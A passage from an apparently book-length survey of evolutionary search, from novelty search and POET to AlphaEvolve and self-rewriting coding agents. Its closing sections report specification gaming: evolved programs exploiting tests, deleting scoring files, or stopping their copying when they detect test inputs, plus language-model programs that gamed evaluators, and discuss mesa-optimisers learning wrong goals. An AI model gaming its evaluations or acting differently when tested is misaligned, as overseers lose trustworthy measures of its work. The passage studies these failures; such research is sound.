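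A single population soon becomes uniform, so it makes only one choice per block. If each choice is a coin toss, the chance of getting ten blocks right is one in 1,024. With islands, about half choose wrongly on each block, and migrants from the successful islands then take over the others. Lässig and Sudholt proved that islands can solve the problem in polynomial time, while one large population, or islands that never communicate, will usually need exponential time. The timing of migration has to suit the problem, because if it comes too early, islands with zeros can take over islands with ones before the difference shows in the score.

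### Rewarding novelty

Keeping a population varied doesn't help much if the fitness function rewards the wrong variants. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that "most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves." This is their stepping-stone argument applied to algorithms. Their remedy, *novelty search*, scores each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from earlier behaviour. A walking robot that falls over in a new way gets a reward. Once the search has used up the easy ways of falling, the robot can do something new only by staying upright for longer.

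The novelty of a candidate *x* is its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ<sub>1</sub>) + dist(*x*, μ<sub>2</sub>) + … + dist(*x*, μ<sub>*k*</sub>)]

Here μ<sub>1</sub> to μ<sub>*k*</sub> are the nearest neighbours of *x* in the current population and in an archive of past behaviours that were very novel when they first appeared. Somebody has to choose the distance measure.

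Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in mazes. They scored a robot's novelty as the average squared distance between where it stopped and where its nearest neighbours stopped. If its three nearest neighbours stopped 2, 3 and 4 units away, its novelty was (4 + 9 + 16)/3, or about 9.7. The ordinary fitness function rewarded robots for stopping close to the goal, which was deceptive because the mazes had dead ends near the goal, and in the harder maze a robot had to move well away from the goal before it could reach it. Novelty search and fitness-based search evolved neural networks with the same settings, and a third method assigned scores at random. Each method had 40 runs of up to 250,000 evaluations.

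| What earned a reward | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the hard maze, rewarding progress towards the goal was no better than rewarding robots at random. On the medium maze it worked, but it took about 56,000 evaluations, compared with about 18,000 for novelty search.

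The obvious criticism of novelty search is that there may be far too many new things to try. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, robots could keep scoring as novel indefinitely by wandering off in slightly different directions. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and search with the ordinary fitness function in 2. In the closed maze, novelty search did about as well as before even when they described each robot by 200 positions along its route instead of one. The difference seems to be that a robot in a closed maze has to learn to avoid walls before it can reach anywhere new.

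The choice of which robot behaviours to compare also matters. Novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs when it compared robots only by their distance from the goal, which made robots in quite different parts of the maze count as the same. Novelty search had no information about where the goal was, but it depended on a person knowing that places were worth distinguishing.

### Keeping a varied set of good solutions

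*Quality diversity* methods respond to this criticism by restoring the score but limiting which candidates compete with each other. In MAP-Elites, an example that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Clune published in 2015, the designer divides the possible behaviours into cells. The algorithm picks a stored candidate, changes it, determines which cell the result belongs in, and keeps it if that cell is empty or holds something worse. For the maze, the cells could be squares of the floor, each storing the robot that reaches it fastest. A slow robot that reaches a remote corner would survive because it competes only with other robots that reach the same corner, and one of its descendants might find the way round to the goal.

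This keeps one early success from taking over, much as islands do, and stops poor candidates from filling the archive. But the designer still chooses the score and the cells, and once good candidates occupy all the reachable cells, there is nothing new left to find.

### Worlds that change with their inhabitants

A fixed world limits every method in this way. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, point out that even a simulator with many adjustable settings can only provide experience of what its designers built it to simulate. Like Clune, they want challenges that are neither too easy nor too hard for the agent, and they argue that a system will become steadily more general only if something keeps finding new ones. Their argument assumes that the search always finds more such challenges and that the agent remembers its old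 solutions, and both are hard to achieve.

Stanley tried letting the challenges evolve, in a simulation where mazes evolved alongside the robots that solved them (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation*, 2021). A robot could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one robot solved it. Neither had to be the best, so selection didn't push the population toward a single winner. Stanley also capped the number of robots that could reproduce by solving the same maze. Otherwise, all the robots could have settled on the easiest maze, and selection could have favored easy mazes. With the cap in place, robots and mazes both became more complex and more varied.

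POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, extended the idea to training. Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley introduced it in 2019, with two-legged simulated walkers on obstacle courses. It works like this:

1. Start with one flat course and one untrained walker.
2. Train each walker on its own course with an evolution strategy.
3. From time to time, copy some of the courses whose walkers are doing well and change the copies at random, for example by adding a gap or making a stump taller.
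4. Discard new courses that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and prefer the most unusual of the rest.
5. Try walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.
6. Retire the oldest courses when there are too many, and return to step 2.

The researchers then took some of the hardest courses POET had solved and trained new walkers on them directly, using the same evolution strategy. The new walkers failed, typically by learning to stop in front of an obstacle. On the most difficult courses, walkers also failed when they were trained on an intuitive sequence of courses that got steadily harder, from flat ground to the target.

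The transfers in step 5 seem to explain part of the difference. On flat ground, one walker had learned to move along with a knee down, which worked well enough that training didn't correct it. A copy was moved to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up, and its upright descendant was later moved back to flat ground and beat the original. This is the clearest evidence so far for the stepping-stone argument, since a harder course provided the solution to an easier one. However, the walkers' networks were trained by an evolution strategy with a clear score that rewarded travelling far with little effort. Selection determined the courses and where each walker trained.

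The first version of POET eventually ran out of kinds of obstacle. An improved version in 2020 generated its courses with small evolving networks, which can produce a much wider range of terrain. It also judged whether a course was new by how it changed the ranking of the walkers, so two courses that looked different but favoured the same walkers counted as similar. In the original, the total number of new courses that POET had both created and solved levelled off, but in the improved version it was still rising when the experiment ended. The improved version still produced only walking courses, though, and no amount of practice on them would have produced a system that could read.

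### Whether anyone can measure open-endedness

A rising count of solved courses suggests open-endedness, but researchers define the term differently. Some definitions require individuals that are more complex and diverse than those the system started with. The artificial life researchers Mark Bedau and Norman Packard looked for new *adaptive* traits, which persist because they are useful, and devised a statistical test of whether such traits keep appearing. Lehman and Stanley required only that new forms keep appearing, hoping that this simpler process would capture much of the same effect.

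Geb, which Channon developed from his earlier simulated worlds, passed Bedau and Packard's test. Yet nothing in Geb approached the diversity or complexity of life. Either the test is missing something important, or a system can be open-ended without ever evolving much diversity or complexity. The second possibility is just as discouraging as the first for anyone who wants to evolve intelligence.

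In a 2024 position paper, Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined open-endedness in terms of an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce next. The products must be *novel*, meaning that if the observer stops updating their prediction model, its predictions get worse over time. They must also be *learnable*, meaning that an observer who has studied more of the history predicts them better. A machine that repeats itself fails the first condition, and one that prints random digits fails the second because studying past digits doesn't help predict the next one.

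By this definition, the robots that wander outside the maze no longer count as open-ended once their habits become familiar, whereas a measure that counted new positions would still include them. The definition also makes open-endedness relative to the observer. A library that keeps surprising a child may hold nothing new for a specialist, and a process might go on producing new things that no human observer could learn from.

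Researchers can't use any of these definitions to prove that a system will keep producing new forms forever. A run that is still producing them after a million generations might stop in the next one, and the improved POET's count was only known to be rising when its run ended. A finite program on a finite computer has a finite number of states, so in the strictest sense it can't be endlessly novel. Researchers can still compare how long different systems keep producing new forms under the same conditions, and they can show that a particular system has stopped. This lets them test a proposed cause of stalling, though they can't prove that a remedy will work forever.

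### What biology has that algorithms lack

In 2021 Risto Miikkulainen and Stephanie Forrest published a list of the ways in which evolutionary computation lags behind biological evolution. A Santa Fe Institute workshop discussed the question that July, and Millhouse and colleagues summarised the discussions. The list starts with open-endedness. It also includes major changes in how organisms are built, such as the step from single cells to bodies, and the way species evolve in response to one another, as Hillis's networks and parasites did on a small scale. An animal also has to feed, escape and mate, so its success doesn't depend on a single score, and its genes affect its body through a long process of growth instead of specifying each part directly.

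The list also includes neutral evolution, the spread of changes that make no difference to fitness. These changes let a population drift to places from which it can reach new improvements. The hill climber that won on the Royal Road drifted in the same way, by accepting flips that left its score unchanged. Stephen Jay Gould gave selection an even smaller role. He argued that the most complex organisms became more complex largely because life began near the minimum possible complexity, so random drift could only lead toward more. If he was right, strong selection could be one reason artificial evolution stalls.

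Millhouse and colleagues admit that nobody knows which of these features matter most or how to build them into a useful algorithm, and the participants didn't settle it either. The roboticist Rodney Brooks suspected that researchers overlook something essential when they think of living things as computers. One participant objected that an algorithm that needs a special mechanism to enforce diversity is already flawed, because diversity should emerge by itself. Stanley largely agreed, and said this was why he preferred minimum standards and limited resources to direct rewards for being different. He thought the simulated environments were a major limitation, because mazes can become more varied but can't become anything other than mazes.

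He also said that it didn't much matter whether the final algorithm was evolutionary, since other learning methods could use the same mechanisms. This weakens the list as an argument for evolving intelligence, because if changing environments and limited resources are what kept life evolving, researchers could add them to systems that learn by gradient descent.

In Sharma's 2026 experiment without a fitness function, a new kind of genome made the agents more complex when changeable surroundings had not, which is relevant to Stanley's view of the environment. The improved POET also kept going for longer after its designers changed how it represented its courses. In both systems, a person identified the part that was holding evolution back and replaced it. Some recent coding agents can rewrite their own programs, so a language model can propose this kind of repair as one of the variations.

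## Evolutionary search in which language models propose the changes

Random changes work much better on strings of bits than on computer programs. If mutation alters a few characters in a page of Python, the program will probably not run. Even when programs are built from pieces that fit together, as in AutoML-Zero, good ones are very rare.

A large language model changes programs using what it has learned from a great deal of code that people wrote. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that receives the code of an image classifier and its accuracy, 86.2 per cent. The model proposes adding layers, so that the network can learn more complex features, and penalising large weights, so that the network doesn't just memorise its examples. Both are standard techniques, and a random bit flip would not be biased towards them. A language model can now do some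 of the work that Turing gave to the experimenter, who would trace a weakness to its cause and think of a fix.

Programs written by language models still fail fairly often. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 mini for 8,000 independent programs to plan data broadcasts through a cloud network, and 38 per cent produced errors instead of a score. But a search needs far fewer candidates when most of them run.

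### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, the forerunner of today's systems, which pairs a language model with an automatic evaluator. Language models often produce plausible but false statements, and the evaluator filters these out by running the code. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), FunSearch found cap sets (sets of points with no three in a line) that beat the best known bounds, as well as better rules for packing items into bins.

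FunSearch evolved one Python function of up to 20 lines, using millions of samples from small models, and larger models didn't help. Its successor AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can evolve whole files of several hundred lines. It needs only thousands of samples and does better with stronger models. It works like this:

1. A person writes a function that scores candidates, supplies a crude but working program, and marks the parts that may change.
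2. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
3. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the person has supplied, such as equations or research papers.
4. A language model writes an edit, usually as pairs of old code and replacement code. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplies many ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies occasional better ones.
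5. The evaluator runs the new program on easy tests, and moves on to harder ones only if the results are promising.
6. The program goes into the database with its scores, and the loop returns to step 2.

Selection happens in the database, which combines ideas from MAP-Elites and from island populations.

For many mathematical problems, the evolving programs searched for solutions rather than being solutions themselves. Each program received the best solution so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early programs tended to make large gains from a poor start, while later ones specialised in small refinements.

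### What AlphaEvolve found

Novikov and colleagues applied the system to mathematics and to Google's own computing. Some of their results, with what they improved on, are:

| Problem | Best before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 complex matrices | 49 multiplications | 48 multiplications |
| Multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 6 matrix | 93 multiplications | 90 multiplications |
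| Spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem | 0.380926 | 0.380924 |
| Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | The rule already in use | Recovers 0.7% of all computing capacity |
| Matrix multiplication code for training Gemini | A rule designed by experts | 23% faster on average |
| Compiler-generated code for FlashAttention, part of a language model | The compiler's version | 32% faster |

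The most striking result was a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. The saving grows with larger matrices because the method can be applied to blocks of a matrix, then to blocks of those blocks. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes five levels, so the count falls from 49<sup>5</sup> to 48<sup>5</sup>, or from about 282 million to 255 million. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they either could not be nested in this way or worked only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1.

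AlphaEvolve reached its result through 15 successive edits to a standard gradient descent program. The edits included adding random noise and a penalty that pulled values towards integers or half-integers. A language model trained by gradient descent wrote the edits, selection determined which ones to build on, and the winning program used gradient descent to search.

The scheduling rule is short enough to explain in full. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

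−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the job goes to the available machine with the highest score. If the job would use 20 per cent of each, the score is −2.4. If it would use 10 per cent of the processor and 30 per cent of the memory, the score is −3.7. The rule therefore avoids using up a machine's memory while leaving processors idle. Google preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning partly because engineers can read it and predict what it will do, which nobody could say of Thompson's evolved circuit.

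On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75 per cent of the time and beat it about 20 per cent of the time. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, later applied it to 67 problems, rediscovering most of the best known constructions and improving several. One improvement was on the Kakeya problem in finite fields, which is to find the smallest set that contains a line in every direction.

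Other systems have since improved on some of AlphaEvolve's results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported figures on five of nine benchmarks. For packing 26 circles into a unit square, AlphaEvolve had raised the largest known sum of radii from 2.634 to 2.63586, and the open-source system ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598.

Novikov and colleagues also switched off parts of AlphaEvolve on two tasks, matrix multiplication and the 11-dimensional spheres. Removing background information from the prompt worsened results on both tasks. On matrix multiplication, results also fell when they used only a small language model, let only one part of the program change, or stopped the prompts from evolving. Without evolution, the model received the same starting program every time and did worse on both tasks. This is good evidence that building on earlier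 programs helps, but that version had neither inheritance nor selection, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

Zhang, Hu, Clune and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Darwin Gödel Machine* in the same month that AlphaEvolve appeared. It improves the program it runs on, whereas AlphaEvolve improves programs that people give it. Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier described a theoretical "Gödel machine" that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests.

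The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with a short program that lets it run commands and edit files. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and those with few working offspring. The agent studies logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, producing a new agent. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of SWE-bench tasks, which involve repairing real software, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. The best agent had better tools for viewing and editing files, made several attempts at each task, and used a language model to choose among them.

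The archive and the self-modification both helped:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, in several programming languages |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, one bad change held back every later version. In the full system, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, much as some Avida populations reached EQU through a harmful mutation. Such drops in performance support the stepping-stone argument, at least for coding agents.

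The winners' scores are probably a little too high, because choosing the top scorer favours agents that got lucky. The best Polyglot agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used for the search but 30.7 per cent on the whole benchmark, which is still a large gain over the starting agent's 14.2. However, people wrote the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and the agents couldn't change them. The language model's weights didn't change either, so all the improvement was in the program around it.

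### Evaluators that evolve

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on an existing benchmark. Many tasks have none, and agents may outgrow a fixed one. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) evolves the evaluators along with the agents. The name comes from Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Hillis's sorting networks and parasites also evolved in response to each other.

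The search runs in periods called epochs. During an epoch, one evaluator, such as a code reviewer built on a language model, grades all the agents. Other evaluators evolve at the same time, and the system checks them against examples that people or objective tests have already labelled. At the end of the epoch, the best of these replaces the current evaluator, and the system erases every score that depended on the old one, because scores from different evaluators aren't comparable.

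To avoid rewarding luck, the system ranks candidates by a cautious estimate of their success rate, typically one they have a 95 per cent chance of exceeding. A candidate that passes 8 of 10 tests scores about 0.53, while one that passes 80 of 100 scores about 0.73. The labelled examples also limit how far the evaluators can drift. If every estimate is within three percentage points of the truth, a new evaluator can be at most six points worse on those examples than the one it replaces.

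On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the evolved agent passed 82.1 per cent of tasks it had not seen during the search, compared with 75.0 per cent for a similar system with a fixed evaluator. The benchmark's own tests still guided the search, and the evolving reviewer provided a second assessment. Scientific writing had no such benchmark, so evolved reviewers learned from real decisions to accept or reject papers and then guided the evolution of writers. A panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of the resulting papers, up from 21.8 per cent. This shows that the writers got better at satisfying AI reviewers, but it doesn't show that scientists would value the papers more.

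### Adding human knowledge to the search

Testing a new network design can take tens or hundreds of GPU-hours. Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) write in *ASI-Evolve* that a system doing such research "cannot afford to explore blindly." Before each proposal, their system retrieves advice from a collection of human knowledge, which for network design began with about 150 entries from 100 papers. After each experiment, another component turns the logs into a short report on what worked and why, for use in later rounds.

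The system produced 1,350 designs for a faster kind of language model, and 105 of them beat DeltaNet, the human design they started from. The best scored 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet, nearly three times the gain of recent human improvements. Xu and colleagues also evolved ways of cleaning training data and new reinforcement learning algorithms. One of these algorithms beat GRPO by 12.5 points on a mathematics competition.

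They found that the human knowledge mainly sped up the early rounds, and that later progress depended more on the system's own results and on the rule for choosing which earlier designs to show the model. Their work therefore supports some form of selection, but not the hope that evolution would spare researchers the need to understand the problem.

### How much of the work selection does

A language model can also produce good programs without evolution. Its guesses are already much better than random, so generating thousands of programs and keeping the best may be enough. Testing whether evolution does better requires giving both methods the same model and budget.

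Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, using Gemini 2.5 models and $20 per problem. One method sampled programs independently. The other showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, without favouring those with high scores. It had inheritance, but selection only removed programs that failed to run. Both methods reported the best program at the end. Here are four of the problems, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference:

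| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Samples based on earlier programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Spheres in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

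On the nine problems, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and sampling based on earlier programs did so on six. Each problem had only one ShinkaEvolve run, so luck may explain some of the differences. AlphaEvolve's results are not a fair comparison because it probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice. But given the gap on the last problem, $20 runs are not enough to conclude that sampling can do everything.

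How people set up a problem often mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs when the prompt contained expert hints, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, AlphaEvolve had improved a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482.

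Oved and colleagues made a larger comparison, with 600 runs across three evolutionary systems and five tasks. They measured computation in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. An evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs, so one proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. An experiment that gives both methods the same number of attempts therefore gives evolution about six times the computation.

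With equal numbers of tokens, evolution's advantage over independent sampling was at most 5 per cent in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, and sampling was slightly ahead in one of those 12. Evolution won by 23 to 28 per cent in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible. The largest advantage in the original scores, a factor of five, disappeared once programs that had gamed the evaluator were excluded.

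Giving both methods equal tokens instead of equal attempts changed the results less than the difference in token use suggests. With the gamed scores removed, evolution's average advantage was only 9 per cent with equal attempts and 7 per cent with equal tokens. The comparison also stopped while evolution was still improving and sampling had almost levelled off, so a longer one would probably favour evolution more.

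The Heilbronn results from the two studies are compatible. Evolution clearly beat independent sampling in the larger study, but in the smaller one, sampling based on earlier programs reached AlphaEvolve's score without favouring high-scoring programs. On this problem, building on earlier programs may help more than choosing the best ones to build on. Inheriting random mutations without selection would not steadily improve programs, but a language model tends to suggest improvements to whatever program it receives. One problem isn't enough to establish this explanation, so it needs a direct test.

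Comparisons like these also depend on how researchers divide their budget between the number of runs and the length of each run. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) varied both and found that, on one task, the system that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty. Longer runs can also waste effort. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports that about 30 per cent of the lines that agents added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. On mathematical problems, tuning the numerical settings of one program from the middle of a run often matched the run's final result. Selection seems to be an inefficient way to tune numbers and more useful for changing a program's structure.

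### Using a stronger model instead

Another alternative to evolution is to use a better model. Zhang and colleagues ran their starting agent and their best evolved agent with different models, and got opposite results on the two benchmarks. On Polyglot, evolution had raised the agent's score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent with the model o3-mini. Switching the starting agent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that had written the modifications, raised its score slightly more, to 32.0 per cent. The evolved agent scored only 33.3 per cent with that model. On SWE-bench, a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not improve the starting agent, which scored 19.0 per cent with it, while the evolved agent scored 59.5 per cent.

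Iacob and colleagues provide a more recent comparison, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE at three levels of reasoning effort. They ran the model in a simple standard program and in the two evolved ones:

| Reasoning effort | Standard program | Evolved with a fixed evaluator | Evolved with changing evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
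| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

At low effort, the better evolved program added 13.3 points. At high effort it added only 2.7, and the program evolved with a fixed evaluator did slightly worse than the standard one. Evolution therefore helped more when the model reasoned less. A high-effort version of the same model had written the edits during the search, so part of the gain may be its reasoning, saved as code that the low-effort version could use. That could be valuable if the agent is used often enough to justify the search, but it is a smaller achievement than finding abilities the model lacked.

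### Whether this vindicates the evolutionary route

The best argument that evolutionary search adds something to the language model comes from AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication. It got below 49 multiplications, which researchers had failed to do for decades, and the same language model did worse when it always started from the same program. The model wrote each edit, but the final program came from 15 edits in sequence, and the system used tests to choose which programs to build on. Neither the model nor any person proposed the final program in advance. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive provides similar evidence, because the system made almost no progress without it. Both results are the kind of new solution that Miikkulainen valued.

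Proponents of gradient descent can reply that it supplied the most important component, the trained language model. Researchers had tried for decades to evolve code through random changes, and these results became possible when a trained model replaced random mutation. AlphaEvolve also improves as its language model improves. In the equal-budget comparisons, sampling the same model many times achieved much of the gain that had seemed to come from selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a model that can already program, so its success can't show that selection would produce such a model from something simpler.

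People also do more of the work than the word "evolution" suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), engineers used it to speed up encryption code, but a programmer still had to supply instructions, starting code and an evaluator. This supports those who want to understand a problem before trying to solve it, although they don't need to understand intelligence to do so.

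These systems are closer to Clune's proposal, in which an outer search improves systems that learn by other means, than to Channon's. AlphaEvolve already does a little of this, since its faster code cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, and Novikov and colleagues suggest training future models on its discoveries. AlphaEvolve still needs the fitness function that Channon wanted to remove, and its developers say its main limitation is that it requires an automatic evaluator. The Red Queen Gödel Machine relaxes this requirement, but people still have to supply examples of good and bad work for its evaluators to learn from.

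## Whether selection can replace specifying a goal

AlphaEvolve works only where someone has written a test that measures how good a program is. People who want to evolve a mind hope to do without such a test, because they expect to recognise intelligence when they see it. Critics object that a mind has goals as well as abilities, and that anyone who evolves one without specifying its goals will still have to decide what it should want.

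The objection consists of two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a fitness function is already a specification, and that selection will favor systems that exploit whatever the function's author left out. The second is that a system selected for achieving a goal does not necessarily have that goal itself, even if the fitness function leaves nothing out.

### High scores without the intended result

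Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, published 32 first-hand accounts of artificial evolution surprising the people who ran it. Clune was one of the organisers, a year before he proposed AI-generating algorithms. Many of the surprises were cases of specification gaming, including these four:

| Experimenter | What they wanted | What they scored | What evolved |
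|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Krcah | Simulated creatures that jump | How far the block that started lowest got from the ground | A pole with a heavy head that fell over and swung its foot into the air |
| MIT Lincoln Labs | A repaired sorting program | Whether the output was in order | A program that always returned an empty list |
| Robert Feldt | Brakes that stop a landing aircraft quickly and safely | Low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot | A force so large that the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero |
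| Charles Ofria | Self-copying programs that never copy faster than their parents | Copying speed in an isolated test | Programs that stopped copying during the test |

Krcah first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that stood still. He replaced this with a score meant to require leaving the ground. Some creatures then scored nearly ten times better than before, and he found out why only by watching them.

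The sorting program came from GenProg, which evolves repairs to faulty software and scores each attempt by the number of tests it passes. The program returned an empty list, which passed because it has no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched stored files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every program a perfect score.

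Feldt became suspicious when nearly perfect brakes appeared almost at once, because he had expected the problem to take many generations. Numbers too large for the simulator's memory rolled over to zero, so a force that would have wrecked the aircraft could count as no force.

Ofria wanted to study how programs evolve to withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to remove the mutations that made them copy faster. His system tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the test always supplied the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. After Ofria randomised the inputs, programs evolved that performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time, and one that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing. He solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along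 each line of descent and deleting any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

We can't judge from these stories how often such things happen, because the organisers asked for surprises and chose the best of 90 submissions. Still, Lehman and colleagues think that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they selected is probably the most common surprise in the field. They attribute it partly to knowledge that experts never think to state. For example, nobody wrote a test to check that a sorted list contained the original numbers, because everyone knows it should.

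People can usually close a gap once they have seen it, and selection is a good way to find gaps. Feldt's experiment led to work on using evolution to test software. But closing one gap sometimes reveals another. When William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, evolution produced an arrangement with all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next results violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

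Gradient descent doesn't prevent a system from gaming its evaluator. In Oved and colleagues' 2026 comparison, trained language models wrote programs that gamed the evaluator, and in Qiu and colleagues' short-answer experiment, only the models trained by gradient-based reinforcement learning produced nonsense. Any method that searches hard for high scores will tend to find easy ways to get them. Gradient descent has fewer opportunities to do this when it trains a network to reproduce known answers, because changing the weights can't delete the answers.

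In all four cases in the table, the experimenter could recognise the failure on sight or soon after looking into it. An evolved mind would be harder to check, because some of its failures might appear only in situations that never arose while it was evolving.

### Passing the test without having the goal

In a 2008 essay on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky argued that evolutionary programming was the wrong tool for building a safe AI. He wrote that it works by chance variation, and that the code it produces does not exactly preserve the target it was selected for. The code will usually do what its author asked under test conditions, but it may do other things too. He expected an advanced AI to rewrite itself many times and wanted its goal to survive every rewrite unchanged.

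Repetition makes small errors serious here. If each rewrite has a 99 per cent chance of preserving the goal, and nobody checks in between, the goal has a 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent, chance of surviving a hundred rewrites. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considers it easier to wipe out humanity than to build a benevolent AI, and gives directed evolution as an example of a method that might be enough for the easier problem.

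The difficulty comes more from incomplete tests than from randomness. A random search would be safe if its test were complete, and removing the randomness wouldn't fix an incomplete test. In one experiment from Lehman and colleagues' collection, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune tried to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were food and which were poison. They changed the answers every generation so that evolution could not build them in. Some of the highest-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could choose correctly by reversing its last result. These networks would have failed as soon as the order changed.

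*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a general account of how a system could come to have the wrong goal. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A chess program that looks ahead for winning moves is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching.

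A training method searches through possible networks, so it is an optimiser too, and Hubinger and colleagues call it the *base optimiser*. If the network it finds itself works by searching through plans, they call that network a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective the *mesa-objective*. Programmers write only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good scores in training.

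Their example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Two objectives would serve it equally well during training:

| Where the agent goes | Score for reaching a door | Score for reaching something red |
|---|---|---|
| A red door, in training | 1 | 1 |
| A blue door, later on | 1 | 0 |
| A red object that isn't a door, later on | 0 | 1 |

Only the last two rows distinguish between the objectives, and neither situation occurs in training, so neither more training in the same mazes nor a better search method will help. If the agent has learned to seek red things, it will still navigate skilfully after the doors change colour, but to the wrong places.

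Hubinger and colleagues distinguish *outer alignment*, the match between what the programmers want and the objective they write, from *inner alignment*, the match between that objective and the one the system learns. Krcah's falling poles were a failure of outer alignment. The agent that seeks red things was correctly scored for reaching doors, so its failure was one of inner alignment.

This account applies to gradient descent, the main concern of Hubinger and colleagues, as much as to evolution. It holds only if a trained network has an internal objective. Some networks may not have one, and Hubinger and colleagues say that the conditions under which one arises are very poorly understood.

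### The human example

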